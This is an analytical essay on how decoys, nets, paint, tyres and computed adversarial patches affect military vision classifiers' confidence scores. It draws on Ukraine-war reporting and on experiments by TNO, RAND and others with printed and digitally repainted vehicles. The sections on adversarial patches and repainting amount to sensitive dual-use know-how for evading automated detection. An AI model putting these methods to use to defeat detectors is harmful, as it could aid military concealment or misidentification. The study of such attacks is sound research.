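The war in Ukraine has produced many reports of decoys, but hardly any concern classifiers. Most of the recent detail on Russian inflatables comes from a *Daily Telegraph* investigation, summarised in TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*. The investigation identified Chinese manufacturers of inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, some of which reportedly cost only a few hundred dollars. The makers advertise certain models as also imitating the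 heat and radio signals of the real equipment, but nobody appears to have checked those claims independently.

The number of decoys in use is just as uncertain. Russia imported at least $121.8 million of Chinese goods under the customs code that covers inflatable decoys, but the code also covers camping and sports equipment. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that the decoys are meant to make Ukraine do intelligence work to check each target and use precision munitions on some of the false ones. Neither article reports how often this succeeds. According to TechRadar, Ukraine also uses wooden replicas of artillery and armoured vehicles to mislead Russian surveillance operators.

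Sandboxx's *Inflatable tanks and artillery* (2023) cites a social media account, AFV Recognition, on a Russian regiment's inflatable tanks, fighter aircraft and S-300 missile batteries. The account considered them especially effective at night because built-in heat packs make them look realistic to infrared cameras. This is an observer's opinion, with no count of people or machines that mistook a decoy for the real thing. Business Insider describes a less successful group of decoy tanks, which a drone filmed in a forest. One tank stood away from the trees and gave the whole group away.

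On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine. United24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, reported that Moscow had claimed a hit on a real F-16 but that open-source analysts had identified the target as a decoy. Charter97's *ВСУ обманули россиян, заманив в ловушку с помощью F-16* (2026) also reports that Russian media celebrated a hit on a real fighter.

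However, Rubicon, the Russian defence ministry drone centre that carried out the strike, said its crew had destroyed a mock-up of an F-16, according to NEWS.ru's *Точный удар «Рубикона» по F-16 на Украине попал на видео*, though the article's headline describes a precise strike on an F-16. TWZ's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (2026) attributes the claim that the aircraft was real to "some observers" and notes that even Rubicon contradicted it.

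The F-16 replica probably misled some headline writers and commentators, but it is unknown whether it misled the drone crew. According to the defence ministry, whose account the Vietnamese site Soha carried in *Drone tấn công mô hình F-16* (2026), reconnaissance had found a full-size training model and commanders ordered the strike after confirming the target. No other source supports this account. None of these reports mentions an automatic classifier, so the strike provides no evidence about classifier confidence.

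Večernji list mentions a wrongly shaped air intake and drooping wings among the clues that exposed the replica, and Info Eduard, a magazine for aviation enthusiasts, adds a yellowed canopy. A classifier could learn to use all three if the picture were sharp enough. Charter97 adds that Ukraine's air force had not used the airfield since July 2022, which no picture of the aircraft would show.

Some decoys have no visible flaws because they are real aircraft. Večernji list reports that Ukraine has a considerable number of genuine F-16s that can't fly, many of them from the United States, for training ground crews. They can also serve as decoys. According to Info Eduard, Russian drones attacked two decommissioned Su-27 fighters without engines at Myrhorod. "Su-27" would have been the correct label for both the picture and the object, and the attacker would still have wasted a drone. The error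 in such a case is not the classifier's but someone's assumption that a fighter on an airfield is a working fighter.

### Mannequins for machines

In November 2026 several Ukrainian outlets reported a decoy that may be aimed directly at classifiers. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine, fitted with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns to imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on trucks and fuel tankers on those roads since May. Russian military bloggers say Ukraine uses Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets by machine vision without a pilot.

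The reports draw on few independent sources. UNN relays *The Moscow Times*, which cites Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels, and TSN's *Росіяни почали виставляти манекени замість військових* relies on one of those channels, Exilenova+. The photographs support the claim that the mannequins exist, but the intention behind them is a guess in every report. TSN calls it an assumption, and UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) says "presumably". UNN says there is no reliable data on the tactic's effect. None of the three describes a drone attacking a mannequin.

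A detector that reported a vehicle in such a scene would be right, because the trucks are real, even if some no longer run. The mannequin adds a human outline in a plausible place, and the evidence from miniatures suggests that a person detector might well give it a high score in daylight.

Russian forces had used mannequins before, apparently against human pilots. In 2024 UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relayed a *Telegraph* report on videos of uniformed dummies lined up in a wood, one of which seemed to hold a launcher. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House pointed out that Russian soldiers often play dead when a drone approaches, and he thought mannequins could make pilots doubt whether they were attacking the right target. A pilot who hesitates may lose the chance to strike, so a dummy can be useful just by causing doubt. A drone that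 attacks whatever scores above its threshold doesn't hesitate, so a dummy is useful against it only if the dummy scores high enough to be attacked.

### People telling real tanks from fake ones

Finnish researchers tested how well people recognise decoys in photographs. Experts chose nine internet pictures of real tanks and nine of fake ones. The researchers resized them to about 600 by 400 pixels and also made a camouflaged version of each by blending in a camouflage pattern at 40 percent. Most of the 28 participants were officers, conscripts or civilian staff of the Finnish Defence Forces.

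Eight people took part in the first experiment. In one block of trials they had to press the space bar as fast as possible for a real tank and do nothing for a fake, and in another block the reverse. Two further blocks repeated the task with the camouflaged pictures. Each block had 50 trials, 40 of which called for a press, so a person who pressed every time would have been right 80 percent of the time. The researchers therefore also calculated a sensitivity index, *d′*, which compares correct presses with mistaken ones:

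*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who presses for 90 percent of the right pictures and 20 percent of the wrong ones has a *d′* of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. Someone who presses equally often for both has a *d′* of zero, no matter how high the hit rate is.

Sensitivity was higher for real tanks than for fakes, and participants were slower and made more errors on the fakes. Camouflage also slowed them down but changed neither their sensitivity nor their error rate. In the second experiment, 20 people looked at each picture for six seconds while a head-mounted device tracked their eyes, and then chose "real" or "fake". They looked more at the tank and switched less between tank and background with fake tanks than with real ones. The researchers' explanation is that decoys lack fine detail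 and rough contours.

The experiment is small, and its 50 trials per block drew on so few pictures that participants saw the same ones repeatedly and could have learned them. Even so, they did worse on the fakes, although they knew that some tanks were fake and were looking for them. An ordinary classifier is trained without any information about fakes. Participants also slowed down, which a supervisor might notice as a sign of doubt, whereas a classifier's score is the only indication of its uncertainty.

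Robitaille reports evidence from more realistic settings. In a 1987 NATO exercise, a decoy that imitated several kinds of signal misled a helicopter pilot at 200 metres. A 1999 US Army field manual cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage, concealment and deception greatly reduced the number of attacks on the correct targets, especially when the plan included decoys. All of this evidence comes from tests of people using the sensors of the time.

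### What heat, radar and movement can add

The argument from identical images applies to any sensor, so if a system uses two, a decoy must match a tank on both. In the example above, 35 decoys looked just like tanks in daylight. If a thermal camera showed that 28 of them were cold while all the tanks were warm, only seven decoys would still look like tanks, and the best possible classifier would be right 93 times in 100 instead of 65. The gain depends on the tanks being warm, and a tank that has stood all night with its engine off may be as cold as a decoy.

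Robitaille considers heat a weak point of decoys, because their heat patterns are often inconsistent or don't change as a real vehicle's does. Inflatech sells a decoy of the M270 rocket launcher with heat sources inside and fabric that imitates the launcher's radar reflection. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, is funding *Combating AI sensors on the battlefield*, a project to develop decoys from graphene-coated textiles whose heat signature can change. The project has a budget of about 1.7 million kronor and is due to end in November 2026. None of the November reports on the Russian mannequins mentions heating, so a thermal camera might expose them at night.

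Decoys have been designed to fool radar for decades too. Lrytas' *Kodėl Rusija pradėjo bijoti Ukrainos dronų-masalų* (2025), which relays an article in *Forbes*, describes the Quail, a small jet-powered drone that American B-52 bombers could release near Soviet air defences. Its wingspan was about a metre and a half, but radar reflectors made it look like a B-52 to an operator. The US Air Force retired it in 1978 without using it in combat. Russia's Gerbera drone is the size of an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone and looks similar on radar, but weighs about a tenth as much and costs perhaps $10,000 instead of $50,000. Some Gerberas carry a small warhead, so a defender who correctly identifies one still can't ignore it.

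Those reflectors only have to make one echo look like another. Radar that forms images also shows a classifier an object's shape, which is harder to fake. *SAIPAS* (2025) notes that attacks on classifiers of such images exist only in simulation. Most of the proposed attacks use corner reflectors, metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar beam back towards its source. It is therefore unclear whether a full-size dummy with reflectors would pass for a tank in a radar image, just as it is unclear how a classifier would score it in a photograph. Robitaille also lists microphones that pick up engine noise, and hyperspectral cameras, which split light into hundreds of bands and can identify materials. These cameras are still experimental and too expensive for wide use on drones.

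A decoy's location is an easier clue to check. Robitaille recounts that during the Kosovo war of 1999, Serbian forces put some of their inflatable bridges where there were no roads. A classifier that examines only the box around the bridge would miss this, but a system that compares the detection with a map could catch it.

Movement can also expose a decoy, but only in some cases. An inflatable tank can't drive away, but a real tank waiting in a wood stays still too. Some decoys do move. The Quail could make two pre-programmed turns and one change of speed, and the company GaardTech builds robotic vehicles that imitate the movements of combat units. With moving decoys, it matters whether the movement fits the appearance, a check that *When appearance and motion disagree* applies to disguised boats.

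An object's failure to move becomes more informative over longer periods. On 29 December 2025 Rubicon published footage of a drone hitting an An-26 transport aircraft at Mykolaiv airport. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 30, 2025* (2025) cites an open-source analyst who found the same aircraft parked there in satellite images going back to 2022. A classifier could have labelled the aircraft correctly in every image, but only comparing the images suggested that it no longer flew.

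## What do nets, paint and added objects do to the score?

A crew that hides a real vehicle wants the vehicle's score to fall below the detection threshold. Armies developed nets and paint to hide things from people, so the effect of these methods on the score depends largely on whether objects that are hard for people to spot are also hard for a detector. The most direct measurements are of soldiers in uniform, not vehicles.

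### Soldiers in camouflage

Testing camouflage uniforms with human observers is slow and expensive. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, asked whether a detector's confidence score could replace the observers in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*. They used YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, without retraining it, and set it to detect only people.

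They first pasted a picture of a man in a grey camouflage suit at many positions in two photographs, one of bushy dunes and one of Amsterdam, making him smaller the farther away he was meant to be. The score fell as he shrank, reaching 0.8 when he was about 60 pixels tall in the dunes and about 40 in the city.

Next they changed the suit, using colours taken from either the dunes or the city. It was either one plain colour or a fractal pattern, a blotchy texture with detail at every scale, like much natural scenery. In the dunes, the plain suit scored 0.46 on average in dune colours and 0.88 in city colours. In the city the difference was smaller, 0.84 in city colours against 0.93 in dune colours. Across all suits, the average score was 0.63 when the colours matched the scene and 0.77 when they didn't.

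Six people, two of them from the research team and none with a military background, then looked at 64 of these pictures, four times each. They pressed a key as soon as they found the man. They also looked away from him and moved their gaze back until they could recognise him out of the corner of an eye. The farther their gaze was from him at that point, the more conspicuous he was.

The team compared the results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pictures in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The detector's score had a correlation of 0.76 with conspicuity and −0.65 with search time, so the men who were hard for people to find mostly got low scores from the detector too.

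Good camouflage lowered the score for the correct label, as an operator would hope, which counts against the claim that deception always produces confident errors. However, the experiment could not have produced a confident wrong label, because a detector that looks only for people can't label a soldier as a bush or a dog.

The agreement was weaker on real footage. The team filmed a soldier in a Dutch woodland uniform walking through a forest and chose 14 frames, with scores from 0.26 to 0.97. The scores' correlation with conspicuity was 0.58, but with so few frames, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.85. Their correlation with search time was −0.30, which could easily be chance. Search times hardly varied because the soldier was easy to spot in every frame.

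The detector's results differed most from people's for the fractal suit in dune colours. Its high-contrast blotches broke up the outline of the arms and legs, and in the city the man's score rose as he moved away, probably because the blotches were no longer visible. People could still recognise him up close from parts of his body. The detector also missed the soldier in the film when he squatted. A uniform that works well against this detector may therefore work poorly against people, and vice versa.

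The correlations measure the order of the scores, not their calibration. Every picture contained a person, and the team reports no false alarms, so every detection was correct. A calibrated detector would have scored them all close to 1. On these pictures, the detector was underconfident when it found a soldier with a score of 0.46.

### Vehicles under cover

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, another TNO team (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 military vehicle types and used them to test versions of CLIP, the model that matches pictures to written descriptions. They masked a fixed share of each picture in grey, either in solid areas such as wide vertical bars or in scattered streaks and dots meant to resemble rain and snow.

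Scattered cover reduced accuracy far more. One model classified 81 percent of the uncovered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when bars covered about 80 percent of the picture, and by 60.2 points, to about one in five, when streaks covered the same share. The team also mapped which parts of the picture influenced a smaller model's answer. With a solid mask, the influential parts stayed on the visible part of the vehicle, but they began to spread to the background when streaks covered only 20 percent of the picture. A net or loose branches probably act more like the streaks than the bars, though a net covers only the vehicle and has its own colour and texture.

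Retraining the last layer of one model on military photographs raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared under the dots. Averaged over all amounts of cover, the retrained model kept 36 percent of its clear-picture accuracy and the original kept 54 percent, so both were right on about 30 to 32 percent of the dotted pictures. The experiment measured accuracy, not confidence scores. CLIP had to choose one of 18 vehicle types every time, so every error was a wrong type and the test could not measure how often it would miss a vehicle.

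*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* reports that a detector trained on 360 photographs of uncovered vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, performed substantially worse on vehicles covered with real nets and branches. Six of the seven types in the camouflage test have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, so covering a few details can make one look like another.

The team then used image-editing models to add camouflage to the training photographs and retrained the detector. Its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels, well-placed boxes and higher scores for right outputs than for wrong ones, rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The test pictures had not changed, so the details needed to tell these vehicles apart must often have been visible under the nets, and the first detector had not learned to use them. Covers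 designed to work against several kinds of sensor were harder to imitate, and precision on those rose by only 4.4 points, after the team had adapted the editing model using 14 real examples.

The US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center ran a similar test on plastic 1/35 scale models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra trained a neural network on pictures of the two vehicles, then altered the models' appearance and photographed them with a smartphone. The changes made the network perform worse, but the abstract gives no figure for the loss and does not list the changes. The scale matters when judging the test, because a strip one centimetre wide on the model corresponds to 35 centimetres on the vehicle. Yu and Chopra call the work an initial foray, and it is better evidence that such changes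 reduce the network's performance than of how much they reduce it.

### Tyres and stripes

In 2023 photographs showed valuable Russian aircraft parked with tyres on their wings, which puzzled observers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI targeting that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane," the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

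Moore was in a position to know, and she called the tyres an unclassified example, so Central Command may have better evidence that it doesn't publish. But she named no model and gave no figures, and by "difficulty" she could have meant a lower score, a missed aircraft or a wrong label. The tyres leave the aircraft's outline intact, so if they do work, they may work as the fractal suit did, by breaking up surfaces that the model relies on but a person doesn't need.

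Pictures of Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes appeared in June 2026, while Ukrainian drones were attacking supply traffic as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy also expected an effect if the patterns were missing from the drone's database.

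That explanation gives a good reason to expect errors, but the score could still move either way. Unfamiliar images can score high, as house numbers did in the tests by Hein and colleagues. De Cubber's other remarks suggest that a low score is more likely here. He argues that engineers must define a military detector's targets narrowly, so that one trained on military buses doesn't report school buses. The more narrowly they define a military truck, the more easily a truck with an odd paint scheme falls outside the definition.

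Ukrainian experts cited by UNIAN were sceptical of the stripes. They compared them to the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, which was designed to mislead optical rangefinders and worked only for large ships at long distances. They saw practically no sense in using it against machine vision, which works on different principles. The U.S. Naval Institute likewise describes dazzle as a way to make a ship's aspect hard to judge, which made it harder for submarines to aim. Because dazzle wasn't designed to defeat classifiers, its history doesn't show that stripes fail against them. The fractal suit is a small piece of evidence that high contrast can lower a detector's score, but it had no stripes and was tested on a man, not a truck.

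A stronger objection is that a human operator who looks at a striped truck will recognise it. Humphreys himself says that a person can easily see through the paint, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, says a human authorises every strike. With the American-made Hornet, one of the drones Ukraine uses, the operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies to it without further help. But one operator may supervise several drones and look mainly at what the software flags, in which case the paint only has to mislead the software.

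Ordinary paint should also do little to mislead thermal cameras, since it doesn't cool an engine. At most, dark stripes would warm up more than white ones in sunshine. The experts RFE/RL interviewed did not discuss heat. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, a Czech field trial by Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues, included a thermal scope but no classifier. In the trial, 23 military students searched for mortars, a vehicle under a net and two decoys at 150 to 400 metres. According to the results table, they found 70 percent of the targets with the thermal scope and 92 percent with the naked eye, yet the conclusion names the scope as one of the two most effective tools. The trial therefore doesn't establish how much a target's heat would help reveal it.

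The students rated their confidence with each of the seven tools from 1 to 5. They gave the naked eye a 5, and gave the thermal scope and a drone, with which they found the fewest targets, a 2. They never rated a tool above one with a higher success rate. However, they knew that someone had hidden things for them to find.

Humphreys expects no paint scheme to work for long. Engineers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and then the Russians would change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes has already appeared. The TNO results with edited photographs suggest that retraining could require fewer new photographs, because engineers can add stripes to pictures they already have. After retraining, the stripes would help the detector, since few civilian trucks have them. Brave1 says its side keeps adapting but gives no details. Neither RFE/RL nor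 UNIAN reports how often a drone missed a striped truck, so the effect on scores remains a matter of expert opinion.

### The object without a score

Van der Burg and colleagues gave a score of 0 to any soldier the detector did not report, which is reasonable for calculating a correlation. They also set the detection threshold at 0.0001 so that almost any response would count. At the usual threshold of around 0.45, an operator would have seen no detection in the film frame that scored 0.26.

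An empty screen can be evidence that nothing is there, but how good that evidence is depends on how often the detector misses things. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 small woods and 100 of them hide a vehicle. The detector misses 10 percent of uncovered vehicles and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the empty woods. It then reports nothing in 10 woods that hide a vehicle and in 855 that don't:

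P(vehicle | nothing reported) = 10 ÷ (10 + 855) = 0.012.

With a miss rate of 10 percent, about one in 86 woods where the classifier detects nothing hides a vehicle. If the crews put up nets and the miss rate rises to 60 percent, the share becomes 60 ÷ (60 + 855), or 0.066, which is about one in 15. The risk is more than five times higher, yet the operator sees the same empty screen. The operator may know the 10 percent rate from tests on uncovered vehicles, but the 60 percent rate depends on what the enemy has done.

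A rule that sends doubtful cases to an analyst doesn't help here, because it applies only to objects that score above the threshold. As camouflage improves, the detector's confidence rightly falls, until the object scores below the threshold and is no longer sent to the analyst.

Repeated looks at a vehicle under a net help less than independent tries would, because the same net covers the vehicle in every frame and the misses tend to occur together. If a detector missed the vehicle in 60 percent of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in all five of five frames would be 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. With the same net in every frame, the chance is likely higher. Changing the angle or the sensor would make the tries more independent.

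Engineers could instead train a classifier to label each wood as "vehicle" or "no vehicle", so that absence gets a score too. This would help with poor camouflage, where a "no vehicle" score of 0.6 would be a warning. But a wood with a perfectly hidden vehicle looks the same as an empty one, so the classifier would wrongly label it "no vehicle" with the same high score, perhaps 0.98.

### When the label changes instead

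Whether an altered vehicle is missed or mislabeled depends partly on which labels the detector can assign. Suppose a detector scores each label separately, with a threshold of 0.5, and gives a green army truck 0.85 for "military truck" and 0.10 for "civilian truck". A coat of white paint changes these scores to 0.30 and 0.62, so the detector reports a civilian truck. Without a "civilian truck" label, it would not report the painted truck at all, because 0.30 is below the threshold.

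The effect also depends on what the alteration leaves visible. Foliage that covers half a tank hides cues without adding new ones, so the scores for all labels may fall together. At close range, where the detector can still detect a vehicle, the label may change to a similar type. Getting it to label a vehicle as something quite different usually requires cues that point to the new label.

Trucks need very few such cues, because armies and civilian firms use similar trucks. De Cubber's explanation of training implies that a detector could learn to rely on green paint and on the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles. If a crew removes both, the detector may give the truck a high score for "civilian truck", and that score would fit what the picture shows. Civilians also use the roads that Ukraine attacks, so lowering the score at which the detector calls a truck military would endanger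 them.

A May article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, recommends coatings and emitters that make a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals resemble those of another platform and imitate the other platform's engine vibration, according to Defense One (2025). This is a proposal, not a test result. If it worked, checking a camera against a thermal sensor would no longer expose the vehicle, because both would support the same wrong label.

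## What do adversarial patches do to the score?

Nets and paint lower a detector's score mostly by hiding details that people also look for. A computed patch can leave most of those details visible, so a person may still recognise the vehicle. The patch's effect on the score depends on its designer's goal.

Some detectors compute their score by multiplying an objectness score by a class probability. A patch can hide a truck from such a detector by lowering either number, but a patch meant to make the operator see "civilian truck" must keep objectness high. Suppose the detector gives a truck 0.9 for each and reports "military truck" at 0.81. If the patch moves the class probability of 0.9 to the civilian label, the detector reports "civilian truck" at the same 0.81. If the patch also lowers objectness to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector no longer reports the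 truck, so the patch has hidden it instead of relabeling it.

### Patches on aircraft

Aircraft are hard to cover with nets, so Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), from TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities, tested patches as a substitute in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*. They pasted patterns onto aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images and ran YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector, on the results.

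In one of the study's example images, the detector gave jets covered with patches of random noise scores from 0.45 to 0.78, apart from one jet at 0.23. Jets with computed patches scored between 0.01 and 0.04, apart from one at 0.14. At the study's threshold of 0.4, the detector reported none of the jets with computed patches.

The random patches serve as a control, because covering part of an aircraft with anything makes it harder to detect. The larger patches covered 4 percent of the box around the aircraft. They lowered the detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, to 52.3 with random noise and to 5.6 with the computed pattern. Patches covering 1 percent of the box separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the aircraft more clearly, with 94.0 for noise and 37.8 for the computed pattern. Patches laid beside the aircraft lowered precision only from 99.0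 to 83.3.

Adhikari and colleagues treated every detection with a confidence of 0.4 or above on the unaltered images as a real aircraft. Their figures therefore measure how much the patches changed the detector's output, not how accurate that output was. They did not print any patches, but they expected a printed patch to have a similar effect because they had varied its size, rotation and contrast while computing it.

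### Printed patterns on cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested that expectation with paper patterns on and around real cars. They had white-box access to the detector, a version of YOLOv3 (2018) retrained to find cars from above. One kind of pattern was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other was a set of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long. The team filmed one street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

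They reported the share of its normal score that a car kept, which is its average score with the pattern divided by its average score without it. A car that normally scores 0.9 and keeps a share of 0.2 scores 0.18 with the pattern. The table compares these shares with those from the team's digital tests, in which they pasted the same kinds of pattern into photographs. The digital columns are 1 minus the average reduction.

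| Pattern and place | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Strips around the car, street | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Roof, car park | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

On the street, the printed roof patterns did about as well as the digital ones. The strips were the most effective pattern on the street in the digital test but the least effective when printed. In the car park, the roof pattern nearly hid one car but lowered another's score by only a quarter. The comparison between digital and printed results is approximate, because the digital columns average over all the cars in the test photographs and the printed column covers three cars that the team controlled.

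In the car park, the pattern worked best on a blue car in the shade and less well on a grey and a white car in the sun, so either colour or light could explain the difference. Even without a pattern, the blue car scored lower than the others. Du and colleagues report no test of a printed random pattern. In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof cut car-park scores by about half, so some of the printed pattern's effect may come from covering the roof.

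Woo and Lee returned to this set-up in 2026, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. In their strongest digital result, strips around the car cut objectness by an average of 85.51 percent. They also report that cars kept between 0.197 and 0.746 of their normal score with printed patches, but these results come from the 2021 study by Du and colleagues. Their table cites that study, and both the values and the frame counts match it. The upper end of the range should also be 0.748, the largest value in the table. The 2026 paper therefore strengthens the digital evidence, but the printed evidence still dates from 2021 and covers one old detector.

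Woo and Lee suggest a plausible reason why the strips did poorly when printed. Strips on the ground work because the detector uses the car's surroundings, so they have to lie in the right place relative to the car. A change of viewpoint or a small mistake in placing them disturbs this, whereas a pattern on the roof stays with the car.

Woo and Lee's figures also show that the average cut in the score is a poor guide to how well a pattern hides things. They computed some patterns with simulated rain, fog and snow and others without. The patterns made without weather cut the score more, and Woo and Lee conclude that allowing for weather did not help. But the patterns made with weather reduced average precision further from its value of 56.22 on unaltered images. The roof pattern made without weather cut the score by 72.59 percent and left a precision of 5.98, while the one made with weather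 cut the score by only 53.76 percent but left a precision of 4.10. The other two layouts they tried showed the same disagreement between the two measures.

A pattern that lowers the average score less can hide more cars. Suppose ten cars normally score 0.9. One pattern lowers eight of them to 0.05 and fails on the other two, so the average score falls by 76 percent. Another lowers all ten to 0.4, a fall of 56 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, the first pattern hides eight cars and the second hides all ten.

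### The desert test

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), from RAND and Georgetown University, got a very different result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in the California desert, mostly from about 120 metres up. They fixed patterns 1.2 metres square to its roof and laid others along its route, then ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the 22 resulting video sequences.

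They found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended, even when they changed the detector, the pattern, the print size or the paper.

The patterns in this test, unlike those of Du and colleagues, were meant to fill the patch with false objects and to stop the detector from reporting real objects nearby. The first effect was clear in digital tests. One of the four detectors had been trained on drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert. With a large pattern pasted into the test photographs, its average precision fell from 0.71 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles it found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector evidently still found the Humvee, but an operator would have seen a screen of false detections, many with higher scores than the real vehicle.

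Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patterns still produced false objects. Patterns pasted digitally into the desert images did too, so the scenery wasn't the cause. They suspect the cause was scale. They had computed some of the patterns for satellite images, in which a pattern 160 pixels wide covers 48 metres on the ground. Printed on a 1.2-metre sheet, it was 40 times too small. In a digital example, shrinking either the pattern or the picture to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect completely. One pattern they had computed to work at varying sizes did no better in the field.

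They concluded that adversarial examples do not seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. It used one vehicle and one type of attack, the team judged some of the results by eye, and two of the four detectors were poor even on unaltered images. Du and colleagues had already made printed patterns work from 40 and 60 metres.

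The two results are compatible, because Du and colleagues gave the deceiver much better conditions. They computed each pattern from hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they would use it, and matched its size in the photographs to its printed size. The RAND team computed its patterns from existing image collections, then filmed under noticeably different conditions and from changing heights. An army hiding trucks from an enemy drone would be closer to RAND's position, because it would know its own roads but not which detector the enemy uses or how high the drone will fly.

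### Repainting the whole vehicle

Later work has tried to overcome some of these obstacles. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report that patterns placed around a target, without covering it, fooled several aerial detectors in real scenes. This is in tension with the weak effect of Du and colleagues' printed strips, and a deceiver would need to know how much of the effect remains at a different place and height. Woo and Lee also cite 2024 research by Wei and colleagues, who found that differences between cameras strongly affect how reliably a printed patch hides a person.

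In the most thorough recent study, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an image-editing model to repaint entire vehicles in photographs instead of adding patches. The new surface imitates either the ground next to the vehicle or something typical of the scene, such as trees in a car park, and also lowers a detector's score. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work and took part in it.

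On aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand, the repainting cut Faster R-CNN's average precision from 98.3 to 18.3. Small computed patches from two earlier methods, tested for comparison, left it at 89.2 and 96.5. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the repainting cut average precision from 85.6 to 15.0.

Fang and colleagues also measured how much of this loss came from ordinary camouflage. When they matched the vehicles to their surroundings without trying to mislead a detector, precision on COCO fell from 85.6 to 67.2. Most of the total loss came from designing the camouflage to mislead the detector.

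The repainting also worked without access to the model. Vehicles repainted to fool one detector lowered average precision by at least 47 points on detectors that the team had not used. The team also tested whether general-purpose image-and-text models could tell that a vehicle was present in the aerial photographs. Accuracy fell from 96.3 percent to about 11 percent, so the models mostly missed the vehicle. This effect is much larger than the one the boat study found when it tested its patch on an unfamiliar detector.

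Broad areas of colour should survive distance and blur better than fine patterns, and the study's results give some support for this. Software that removes fine detail raised Faster R-CNN's precision on the repainted COCO vehicles only from 15.0 to 29.8. When the team moved repainted vehicles into other backgrounds of the same general kind, including rainy, foggy and winter scenes, precision still fell from 99.5 to 38.2.

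But they have not painted a vehicle. For their physical test, they projected the altered images onto 3D-printed models, 18 centimetres long, in a nearly dark room and photographed them with a phone. The test covered 15 images. It included a real camera and a real surface, but not sunlight, a change of viewing angle or a drone's distance. The editing model also works from single pictures, which don't show the vehicle's far side, so anyone painting a truck from its output would still have to decide how to paint the hidden surfaces.

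The later digital methods are much better than the one RAND tested, and they transfer between detectors. But none of this later work repeats RAND's experiment, which used a full-size vehicle moving through open country under a drone at changing heights.

### Patterns meant to change the label

There are fewer measurements of relabelling. Adhikari and colleagues mention earlier research by Aurdal and colleagues, whose patches made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian. A classifier of this kind must pick a label, whereas a detector can also report nothing. In the boat study, the patch never made a detector report a harmless vessel.

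Licence plates offer a clearer comparison, because Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested both aims on the same system in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*. The system was an open-source plate reader, in which a detector finds the plate and gives a confidence score, and a second network reads the characters inside the detected box. Kalidasu and Ganapathy printed patterned borders that surround a car's plate without covering any of it. They designed one border to disrupt the reading in any way, and another to make the system output a particular wrong number that differed from the real one in two characters. They had white-box access to both networks, and photographed the car from up to about 15 metres away by day, at dusk and at night.

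| Result, compared with no border | Border meant to disrupt | Border meant to impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct readings, printed | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| Fall in confidence, printed | 17.8% | 3.2% |
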